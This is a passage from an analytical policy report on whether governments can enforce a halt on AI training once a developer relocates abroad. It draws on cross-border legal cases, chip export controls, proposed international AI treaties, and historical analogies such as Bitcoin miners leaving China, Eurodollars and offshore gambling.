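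### Why a foreign court refuses

Public law is the law by which a state governs, unlike the contract and property law that private people use against each other. English-speaking courts have long declined to enforce another state's public law on its behalf. Howard's *Interstate Conflicts and the Enforcement of An Australian State's "Governmental Interests"* (2025) quotes the textbook *Dicey and Morris* for the rule that English courts cannot enforce, directly or indirectly, "a penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign State". A government that collects a fine through a foreign court is using its power on foreign soil, which the *Lotus* judges said it may not do without permission.

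In 1955 the House of Lords applied the rule to a company that had supplied Delhi with electricity, sold its business to the Indian government and sent the proceeds to England. India then asked for tax on the sale, and the judges refused to let it collect.

The rule is settled for penal and revenue laws. Howard notes considerable doubt outside Australia about the third category, "other public law", which would include a halt order. The leading Australian case concerned a spy's memoirs.

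### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had settled in Tasmania and written a book about his work, *Spycatcher*. In 1985 the British government sued in New South Wales to stop its publication. It sued as a former employer, making the ordinary private claims that Wright had broken his contract and his duty of confidence. It did not rely on the Official Secrets Act, a criminal statute that an Australian court would not enforce.

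The High Court of Australia rejected the claim in June 1988. Six of the seven judges looked past its legal form to the interest Britain was trying to protect, which was the security service's ability to do its work. For the third category, they preferred the term "governmental interests" to "public laws", meaning interests that arise from powers only a government has. Britain's right to Wright's silence came from "an exercise of a prerogative of the Crown", the protection of national security. The judges therefore could not enforce it, and they did not need to decide whether Wright had broken his duties. The seventh judge, Gerard Brennan, reached the same result on grounds of public policy.

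This reasoning would defeat a government's claim even if it had written a duty to stop training into a contract, perhaps as a condition of a subsidy, and sued on the contract after the developer left. Britain's contractual claims against Wright failed because their purpose was to protect national security. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is safer from this objection because a company would enforce it.

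Judges in New Zealand, where a newspaper had published extracts, were more sympathetic. Sir Robin Cooke thought it "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security, according to a summary of *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd*. Britain still lost. lawreports.nz's *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd (No 2)* (1988) records that the Court of Appeal also dismissed its claim for damages and the newspaper's profits. One problem with Cooke's approach is that judges would have to decide which foreign governments are friendly. Australia has kept to the stricter rule, and its Federal Court followed the High Court's 1988 Spycatcher decision in 2003.

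Britain could enforce its interest only at home, and it kept doing so even after that made little sense. In July 1987 the House of Lords voted three to two to keep temporary injunctions against English newspapers over *Spycatcher* (judgment on BAILII). By then an American publisher had the book on sale, and British travellers were bringing copies back from New York.

A state that owned the model would have a stronger claim. In 2007 the English Court of Appeal allowed Iran to sue a London gallery for the return of antiquities, because Iran claimed them as their owner. If the United States had bought a model's weights before anyone copied them to Oslo, it could make a similar argument. Taking ownership by law after the copying would probably not work, since courts rarely recognise a state's confiscation of property that was already outside its territory.

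Parliaments can also change the rule by statute. Since 2013 Australia and New Zealand have enforced each other's civil penalties and some fines for regulatory offences. Two governments that trusted each other's AI regulators could do the same for halt orders, but they would have to pass the law before they needed it.

### Requests for evidence

Governments use mutual legal assistance mostly to get evidence from one another. An American prosecutor sends a request to the Justice Department, which sends it to the host country's ministry, which finds a local prosecutor or judge to act on it. The reply returns by the same route. In 2013 a panel that President Obama had appointed to review American surveillance reported, in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention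 Committee (2014) found that requests normally took six to 24 months in the states it assessed. Both figures are more than a decade old, but later European reforms used similar ones as a baseline.

The treaties do not normally provide for a request to shut down a lawful business. The nearest thing is a request to freeze property used in a crime, which might include chips. Most states would first check whether the developer had committed a crime under their own law.

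The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 has a faster procedure. Its roughly 80 parties include the United States, Norway, Britain and Japan, but not China, Russia or the UAE. Each must keep a contact point that is available at all hours. A state can ask another to preserve stored data before formally requesting it, and the host must then keep the data for at least 60 days. The host generally cannot refuse on the ground that the conduct is legal on its own territory. Officials could use this procedure to stop a developer from erasing its logs in a rented Norwegian data centre. The request would not stop the training run, and it might oblige the data centre to keep a copy of the weights that Washington wanted deleted.

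EU members have gone further among themselves. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state has been able to order an online service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders, too, cover data and do not let the prosecutor stop a customer's work.

Police in different countries can act together within a day if they have planned for months and agree that the conduct is criminal. In January 2012 the United States charged the file-sharing company Megaupload and its founder, Kim Dotcom, with copyright crimes. American officials took the site offline while New Zealand police arrested Dotcom near Auckland and Hong Kong customs froze the company's money. But the site's most important servers were in Virginia, so American officials could shut them down without foreign help. Extradition was much slower, though, and New Zealand's justice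 minister did not sign the order against Dotcom until August 2024.

### Meng Wanzhou

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect to another state for trial. It appeals to a government that cannot reach a developer's machines, because a director who expects arrest abroad may obey. Meng Wanzhou's case shows that extradition is unreliable.

Canadian police arrested Meng, the chief financial officer of Huawei and daughter of its founder, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of a company that did business in Iran, which exposed the bank to penalties under American sanctions. A Canadian judge released her on bail of C$10 million after ten days. She lived in her own house in Vancouver, wearing an electronic ankle monitor, and remained Huawei's chief financial officer.

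Her lawyers relied first on dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Canada had dropped its comparable sanctions on Iran by the time of her arrest, and they argued that the American case was really about sanctions. Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes disagreed in May 2020, almost eighteen months after the arrest. She held that the essence of the accusation was fraud, which is a crime in Canada, and that the American sanctions only helped to explain why the alleged lie could hurt the bank.

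Meng's lawyers also argued that the Americans had abused the process. President Trump had helped their argument by telling Reuters that he might intervene if it would produce a better trade deal. Hearings ended in August 2021, but Holmes never ruled. On 24 September Meng agreed with American prosecutors to defer the charges, and she flew home after 1,028 days in Canada.

China had retaliated against Canada, which was only carrying out its treaty with the United States. Nine days after the arrest, it detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and released them as Meng left Vancouver. It also blocked canola from two large Canadian exporters and suspended imports of Canadian meat for several months.

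Holmes's ruling would give prosecutors a way to extradite the directors of a relocated developer if they had lied to a bank, a chip supplier or a regulator about what they were doing. If they had moved openly, the only charge would be training a model without permission, which does not seem to be a crime in Norway, so its courts would probably refuse extradition. Norway also does not normally extradite its own citizens to countries outside Europe. Any director who was arrested might get bail, as Meng did, and could presumably keep managing the company.

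### What Washington asked for in 2022

Allied governments have been much more useful when they wrote their own rules. The controls that the United States imposed on China on 7 October 2022 covered chip-making machines as well as AI chips. American companies dominate many kinds of chip-making machine, but not lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet machines. ASML and Japanese companies make the next most advanced type, deep ultraviolet machines.

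*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China advanced lithography machines and to keep their companies from replacing the American equipment that China could no longer buy. The Netherlands had already blocked exports of extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019, so the harder request concerned deep ultraviolet ones. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S* reports that both allies feared foreign competitors would take their place in the Chinese market.

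The United States had moved first partly to show that it would bear the costs it was asking others to bear. A government seeking an ally's help with a halt order could make the same argument if it had halted its whole industry. Its case would be much weaker if it had stopped one company while that company's domestic rivals kept training.

The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 and published almost nothing about it. Mayer Brown (2023) noted at the time that the allies would draft their own measures rather than simply adopt the American rules.

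| | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Public-security clause of the EU's 2021 export control regulation |
| Announced | 31 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| In force | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Days since the American rules | 289 | 329 |
| Equipment | 23 types | Selected advanced machines, including some deep ultraviolet lithography |
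| Destinations | All, with an easier procedure for trusted countries | All outside the EU |

Neither rule named China. The Dutch government called its measure "country neutral", according to The Independent's *Dutch semiconductor machine export restrictions to come into force in September*. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, cited Dutch national security. The Netherlands could therefore present the controls as its own policy, and ASML had to obey them as Dutch law, without the doubts that Sensor had raised in 1982.

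China retaliated here too. Days after the Dutch rule appeared, it announced licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

### What the allied rules missed

American law barred American companies from selling even older general-purpose equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese rules controlled listed types of machine, so those plants could still buy older Dutch machines that were not on the list. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, allies mostly lack counterparts to the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule and the controls on what a state's own citizens may do abroad. EU countries have to use sanctions law to single out a company. CSIS also stresses that allies do have the power to impose some controls, so a gap in their controls can reflect a lack of willingness or staff.

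Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, though this was partly because ASML was filling old orders. If a developer learned in October that its host country would ban large training runs the following September, it would have time to finish several.

Going through a treaty body would have taken even longer. The main forum for such export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds items by consensus, and Russia is a member. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years.

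In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its export controls to more deep ultraviolet chip-making machines (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The United States had claimed the right to license exports of some of those machines since 2023. ASML now applied to the Dutch government for these licences instead, so the Netherlands had accepted the restriction but regained control over licensing.

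In 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed the MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to the same limits as their American competitors. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes a 150-day deadline for allies to align their rules and a continuing gap over servicing machines already in China. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

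On 30 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took his objections to a meeting of EU ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Netherlands has tightened its own controls on chip-making machines several times since 2019, so the dispute is mostly about who sets those controls.

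An ally can move faster against one project if it already has a suitable law. Norway's Security Act lets the government stop an activity that poses more than a trivial risk to national security. In 2021 the government used it to block Rolls-Royce's sale of an engine maker in Bergen to a Russian-controlled company, about seven weeks after Rolls-Royce announced the deal. A Norwegian minister could probably use the same power against a data centre, but Washington would first have to convince the minister that a model there was dangerous, and its evidence might be classified.

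### One halt for several countries

Some researchers want states to settle this in advance. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods.

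Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The coalition would also restrict research into more efficient training, because it would let developers build dangerous models under the limit. Moving between member states would not help a developer, since each would have to enforce the same limits. Against a state that stayed outside and kept training, the coalition could use export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or force.

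The plan's most obvious practical weakness is its threshold of sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers. BIS set its threshold for remote access nearly fifty times higher. Supporters can answer that inspectors would not have to find every pair of servers, because the most dangerous projects would need thousands of chips, which draw a lot of power and come from very few factories. This is convincing for large training runs but less so for research, which can take place on a few machines or on paper. The threat of force is harder to defend, since it might deter a small haven but would not be credible against a nuclear power. The plan would also require both of its proposed leaders to give up a race that each thinks it can win.

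Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose a gentler incentive in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose much of its market, and the country would have a reason to meet the standard. The plan depends on the large markets joining, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether a foreign product used a forbidden model in its supply chain.

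Cloud companies could enforce a shared halt with less new administrative machinery. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers of computing power should secure models, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut them off when a regulator requires it. The largest providers serve customers in dozens of countries, so an instruction to one provider could still apply after a developer moved from Virginia to Malaysia. But providers cannot cut off a developer that owns its chips, and if they respect customers' privacy, they can see how many chips a customer uses more easily than what it is computing. Host governments may also object to American companies enforcing rules on their territory, and providers may give way to them, as Microsoft did when Nayara sued in Delhi.

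### The US-China dialogue

Any shared halt would need the United States and China, which have no extradition treaty with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

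On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says Xi called for joint work to keep AI "under human control". In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

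Neither government has announced inspections, a limit on training, or a promise to act against a project that the other has halted. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but mainly to share open models and help poorer countries use them. An American official could use the incident channel to warn Beijing that a forbidden training run had moved to a Chinese data centre, but Beijing would be free to let the run continue.

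## Bitcoin miners leaving China in 2021

In 2021 China shut down its large Bitcoin mining industry, and much of it started again abroad within months. Beijing did not pursue the miners or ask other governments to stop them. The episode provides the best measurements of how fast computing can leave a country that bans it, though mining is much simpler than training an AI model.

Bitcoin is a digital currency that keeps its transactions on a public ledger, and mining means adding new blocks of transactions to that ledger. A miner's machine runs a block and a trial number through a fixed formula, changing the number until the result falls below a target. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins. The ledger records the target and the time of every block, so anyone can estimate how many attempts the world's miners are making each second. At the normal pace of one block every ten minutes,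 miners find 144 blocks a day. If they find only 72 and the target has not changed, about half the machines have probably stopped. The software adjusts the target roughly every two weeks to restore the normal pace. AI training leaves no such record, so outsiders could not use this method to tell how much of it a ban had stopped.

### From the first warning to the power cut

Beijing had discouraged mining for years, but some remote regions welcomed it for the revenue, according to Fortune (2021). That changed in May 2021. Inner Mongolia opened a platform for tip-offs about miners on 18 May, and on 21 May a central government committee on financial stability announced a crackdown on mining and trading.

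The provinces then acted one after another. In early June the governments of Qinghai, Inner Mongolia and Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered miners to stop, Forkast reported. Yunnan made miners who bought electricity directly from power stations connect to the state grid, which would make it easier to cut off their power later.

Many miners expected Sichuan to spare them because its hydropower is plentiful in the rainy season and causes few emissions. But on 18 June the province told power companies to stop supplying 26 mining projects by 20 June, and to look for other projects and report by 25 June (China Banking News). *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021) cites Chinese media reports that the power went off at midnight on Sunday 20 June. Within a day, some large Chinese-backed mining groups had reportedly lost 20% to 40% of their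 computing power.

The detailed national rules came three months later, on 24 September, when the planning agency NDRC, the central bank and nine other bodies published a notice that banned new mining projects. The notice also made the ban a criterion for judging local governments' energy savings, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). A separate circular that day dealt with cryptocurrency trading. In November the NDRC said it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organisations that mined, and it threatened offenders with punitive electricity prices.

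Officials therefore acted mainly through the power companies, which could disconnect a mine without waiting for a court. The power cut in Sichuan came 30 days after the committee's warning.

### The fall and the recovery

The total computing rate of Bitcoin miners worldwide hit its low on 27 June, at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). An exahash is a billion billion attempts to find a block. Daily figures vary by chance because miners find blocks at random. Rauchs (2021) put the fall for June at 38% in *Geographic shift*, presumably using figures averaged over longer periods.

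The total hash rate regained about 20% over July and August. On 21 December, 177 days after the low, it reached 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. These totals come from the ledger, so they are fairly reliable, but they don't show how much of the recovery came from Chinese machines that had moved, from new machines, or from miners in China who had quietly resumed mining.

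Estimates of each country's share are less reliable. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' attempts and divide the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked several pools where their members' internet addresses were and applied the result to the whole world. According to its *Methodology*, the sample covered between 32% and 38% of the total rate. A miner can distort the figures by connecting through a server in another country. Germany and Ireland had a combined estimated share of 9% in August 2021, although the researchers knew of little mining in either country.

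| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The first three columns are Cambridge's estimates. The last comes from Philpot (2026), *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, published by Luxor. Luxor sells services to miners and estimates location by a different method.

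China's share of mining had been falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019. Some of that decline may reflect a change in the sample, which the American pool Foundry joined in February 2021. The 38% fall in the world total is a useful check because it does not depend on internet addresses, and it suggests that China had at least about 38% of the total when its miners shut down.

Cambridge's figure of zero for mining in China in August is wrong. In September the figure jumped to 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total, and the researchers doubted that anyone could find or build that many hidden sites in a month. They thought many miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign servers until they felt safe using Chinese ones. Cambridge's figures support this, since they imply that the world total grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September while China's rose by 30 EH/s.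 The rest of the world therefore appeared to lose about 14 EH/s just as machines were arriving from China. Some of the mining that Cambridge counted abroad in August was probably in China.

### Where the machines went

The United States gained the most, with its computing rate rising from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. More than half of that capacity was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Cambridge suggests that miners chose these states for their cheap electricity, available sites and favourable laws. American mining had been growing faster than the world total before the crackdown, so not all of this increase came from China. Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang and had cheap coal power, more than doubled its share of global mining between April and August 2021.

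Chinese miners were used to moving. Every year many took their machines from Xinjiang, where electricity came mainly from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, and then back. Rauchs (2021) found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. A typical machine weighs about 15 kilograms, so workers can stack hundreds in a lorry.

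Miners leaving Sichuan had to compete for sites with large power connections, because many others were leaving at the same time. Container freight was scarce and expensive in 2021, and the United States charged an extra 25% tariff on Chinese-made machines. Nobody seems to have measured how much each obstacle delayed the move. Sites and deliveries were still a problem years later. In a survey of 49 mining companies for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), 47% called the lack of places to install machines a serious limit on growth, and 45% said the same of logistics, such as late deliveries.

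### What the new hosts did

Kazakhstan's mining boom was short. Its miners' computing rate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021, four months after the power cut in Sichuan. Repeated power failures then forced miners to stop, and a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest did so again in January 2022. The government raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered mines. It later rationed electricity to miners and required them to sell coins through exchanges in its financial centre. By June 2026 Kazakhstan had only about 15 EH/s, although the world total was five times what it had been in January 2022. The government has since signed a decree offering tax exemptions and allowing mining with gas power, so it may want some miners back.

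Other hosts have also set limits. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in 2025, after its hydropower had drawn miners from abroad. Norway turned against new mining facilities the same year. Some Canadian provinces restrict mines, while others support them. Each host changed its position because of its own electricity supply or politics, without any request from Beijing. An AI developer would face the same risk, since a large data centre competes with households and factories for power.

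### Mining that stayed in China

Cambridge's map stops at January 2022, when China still had 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining power, or about 40 EH/s. Later estimates come mainly from Luxor, which combines data on mining pools, machine sales and the software that runs the machines (Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026)). The sales data helps because miners who hide their internet addresses still have to buy machines.

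Luxor estimated China's hashrate at about 145 EH/s in October 2025, or 14% of the world total. That was nearly as much as the whole world's hashrate in January 2021, though it took far fewer machines because newer ones are much faster. By June 2026 Luxor's estimate had fallen to 115 EH/s, a drop Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang.

There is little independent evidence. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) cites people in the trade who said brokers were sending large batches of machines to Xinjiang, but it could not verify this. It also reports rumours from anonymous accounts that police had raided farms there and seized hundreds of thousands of machines. Luxor and TheMinerMag both serve the mining industry, and TheMinerMag relied on Luxor's figure for the total. The exact share is uncertain, but both companies agree with Cambridge that a lot of mining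 survived the ban.

Cambridge found that hidden miners mostly ran small, scattered sites, often with off-grid electricity. The 2021 orders relied on the power companies, so a mine powered directly by a small dam was much harder to shut down.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Mining was easy to move largely because each machine works alone. A pool sends it a short description of the next block, and the machine returns its results over an ordinary internet connection. If a miner sent a hundred machines to Texas and a hundred to Kazakhstan, each machine would earn money as soon as someone plugged it in. Training a large AI model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. A developer with a tenth of its chips in Norway and the rest held at customs could do little with that tenth.

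An AI project that moves abroad needs a different kind of site than Bitcoin miners do. Cambridge estimates that Bitcoin mining used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in mid-2024, an average of almost 16 gigawatts. That is about three times the planned capacity of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but miners could divide the demand among many sites, including remote gas wells and small dams. A frontier training run may need a hundred megawatts or more in one place, and new AI data centres usually take more than a year to build. Such a site is also harder to hide from the local power company than a shed full of mining machines.

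An AI site costs far more than a bitcoin mine. Cambridge cites a J.P. Morgan Research estimate that building and equipping a site to sell AI computing costs about $40 million per megawatt, while its own figure for mining is at most $1.2 million. At those prices, a 100-megawatt AI site would cost $4 billion and a mine of the same size at most $120 million. A miner who chose the wrong country could sell the mine and build one elsewhere, but few AI developers could afford to build a second site.

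The supply of mining machines is more like the supply of AI chips than it may appear. Three manufacturers founded in China (Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan) have more than 99% of the market, although many traders sell new and second-hand machines. Beijing could have made it much harder for miners to leave by banning exports of the machines, but it doesn't seem to have tried. The United States already licenses exports of AI chips, so it would be better placed to stop a developer from taking its hardware abroad.

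Miners also don't need customers, because the Bitcoin software rewards whoever finds the next block, wherever that person is. An AI developer needs paying users or backers who will cover its costs, and sanctions can frighten both away.

On the other hand, a miner's business consists almost entirely of machines, which he has to ship, sell or leave behind. An AI developer can abandon its chips, send its weights over the internet and rent chips elsewhere. It can even move an unfinished training run, because engineers save copies of the model as training proceeds. To continue the run, it needs a large enough cluster and staff who know how to use it. Chinese developers had already shown in Malaysia that they could bring only their data and train a model on rented machines.

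The miners have also made it easier for AI developers to find a site. Many mining companies now convert their power connections and buildings for AI, which Cambridge says can be much quicker than starting from nothing. Listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in AI and related contracts, according to Luxor. But conversion costs roughly $9 million per megawatt, excluding chips, J.P. Morgan Research estimates. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, says miners can switch off instantly when electricity is short, but the AI facilities replacing them cannot yet do so. A country with a weak grid might therefore tolerate miners but not a large training run.

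China could count the miners' departure as a success even if they kept mining elsewhere, because it wanted to save electricity, reduce its own emissions and limit financial speculation at home. The benefit to the world is doubtful, and Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. A government that halted an AI model because criminals anywhere could use it to attack power grids would gain very little if the developer resumed work in another country.

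## Offshore dollars, online gambling, crypto exchanges and fertility medicine

Most industries that move abroad to escape a rule still need something from the country they left, such as its customers or its banks, though the Bitcoin miners who left China did not. Dollar banking in London, online gambling, cryptocurrency exchanges and a New York fertility clinic all had such needs, but to very different degrees.

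### Dollars in London

From the 1930s, the Federal Reserve's Regulation Q capped the interest that banks in the United States could pay on deposits, but it did not apply to a British bank that accepted dollars in London. Dollar deposits outside the United States became known as Eurodollars.

The British bank Midland started the offshore dollar business in 1955 because it was short of sterling. According to the St. Louis Fed (2022), it offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, more than Regulation Q allowed American banks to pay. It immediately sold the dollars for sterling and agreed to buy them back later at a premium of 2.125%. The sterling therefore cost Midland 4%, when the Bank of England's official rate was 4.5%.

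Historians and bankers disagree about how much of this was an escape from American rules. Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* explains Midland's innovation mainly by conditions in Britain, including high interest rates and restrictions the banks had imposed on themselves. In *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*, Wriston (2007) blames Regulation Q, which kept foreigners from earning world rates on dollars they deposited in America. He was not neutral, since he had run Citibank, which did a lot of this business. Both can be right, since Midland wanted dollars because it was short of sterling, and depositors were willing to send them because of the American cap on interest rates.

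An American tax then pushed bond sales to London too. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy proposed a tax of up to 15% on foreign securities that Americans bought from foreigners, to slow the flow of dollars out of the country. Congress passed the tax in 1964 and backdated it to the announcement. Foreign companies and governments that had sold dollar bonds in New York began selling them in London, to buyers who did not owe the tax. London banks had arranged a dollar bond for an Italian motorway company a few weeks before Kennedy's proposal, so the tax sped up a market that had already begun.

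Washington could interfere with the London dollar market, since London banks moved their dollars through accounts at American banks. But the market suited American officials. Foreigners who earned good interest on dollars in London had less reason to exchange them for American gold. American companies could borrow there for their foreign factories without sending more dollars out of the country, and American banks earned profits in their London branches. The Federal Reserve did intervene in 1969, when it made American banks hold reserves against money they borrowed from their foreign branches.

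The Bank of England welcomed the foreign business as long as it did not disturb sterling. Wriston notes that the Bank left the Eurodollar market alone even when Britain put controls on its own currency. At the end of the 1970s, American officials proposed reserve requirements for offshore deposits in every country, but they could not get other governments to agree.

Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the interest ceilings, and the last ended in 1986, about three decades after Midland's first deposits. From December 1981, banks in the United States could also serve foreign customers through separate accounts free of the ceilings and reserve requirements. Some business returned, but London kept a large dollar market.

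A London deposit could also be beyond the reach of an American order. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, including those in the foreign branches of American banks. Bankers Trust, a New York bank, then refused to pay out a Libyan bank's dollars in London. The Libyan bank sued in London, and in 1987 an English judge held that English law governed the London account and ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $290 million. The US Treasury then gave the bank permission to pay.

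### Bets placed in Antigua

The Wire Act of 1961 forbids betting businesses to take sports bets over telephone lines across state or national borders. In the mid-1990s bookmakers began setting up in Antigua, Costa Rica and other small countries, where they took bets from Americans by phone and over the internet. A bookmaker needed only a local licence, some servers and staff to answer the phones.

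American prosecutors could reach the people who came home. Jay Cohen, an American who co-founded World Sports Exchange in Antigua, flew back to fight the 1998 charges against him. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to 21 months. His partner Steve Schillinger stayed in Antigua and never stood trial.

In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on the industry's behalf. According to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, Antigua argued that three federal laws together kept its companies from selling gambling to Americans. The United States replied that it had never opened gambling to foreign trade, but the WTO's Appellate Body decided in April 2005 that it had. The judges accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied them equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse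 races.

Antigua gained very little from the case. In December 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to withhold $21 million a year in trade benefits, including protection for American copyrights, although it had asked for $3.4 billion. According to IP-Watch (2017), Antigua's ambassador complained that after 14 years the United States had still not complied, while American gambling companies thrived. The US trade representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists it as "Pending".

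American officials meanwhile went after executives and payments. In July 2006 federal agents arrested David Carruthers, the British chief executive of BetonSports, as he changed planes in Dallas on his way to Costa Rica. He eventually went to prison. That September police at a New York airport arrested Peter Dicks, the chairman of the British company Sportingbet, on a warrant from Louisiana. New York's governor declined to send him there, and Dicks went home.

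In October 2006, a new federal law made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for unlawful internet bets. Gambling companies listed on the London stock exchange left the American market almost at once. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, gave up about three-quarters of its revenue. Private companies took over much of its business. One of them, Absolute Poker, announced that the US Congress had "no control over" its payment transactions.

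Their escape lasted another four and a half years. The U.S. Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011) describes the case that prosecutors unsealed on 15 April 2011 against eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. Most American banks would not process poker payments, so, according to the prosecutors, the companies disguised players' money as payments to hundreds of invented online shops that claimed to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls. After banks kept finding and closing these accounts, the companies' payment agents approached small banks in financial trouble. One agreed to process the payments in return for a $10 million investment.

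Prosecutors obtained an order restraining about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries and sought at least $3 billion. They also seized five internet domain names, which they could do because an American company keeps the register of addresses ending in ".com". Eight of the eleven defendants were outside the United States that day.

The companies stopped taking American players' money, and prosecutors let them keep operating elsewhere. PokerStars and Full Tilt got their domain names back for limited purposes. Absolute Poker's agreement with the U.S. Justice Department allowed it to serve players outside the United States under an independent monitor. Full Tilt turned out not to have the money it owed its players. In a later notice on *United States v. Pokerstars et al*, prosecutors alleged that Full Tilt had passed large amounts of players' deposits to its owners. PokerStars took over Full Tilt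 in 2012 as part of a $731 million settlement.

The founder of PokerStars, Isai Scheinberg, lived on the Isle of Man and was the last of the eleven to appear in court. He came to New York in January 2020, after the United States sought his extradition from Switzerland. He paid a $30,000 fine and served no further time in custody. His company earned money from players in other countries throughout.

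Online gambling returned to the United States mostly because the law changed. Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey began licensing online poker in 2013, and PokerStars came back with a New Jersey licence in 2016. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. Some offshore sites still take bets from Americans in states where that is illegal.

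### Exchanges without an address

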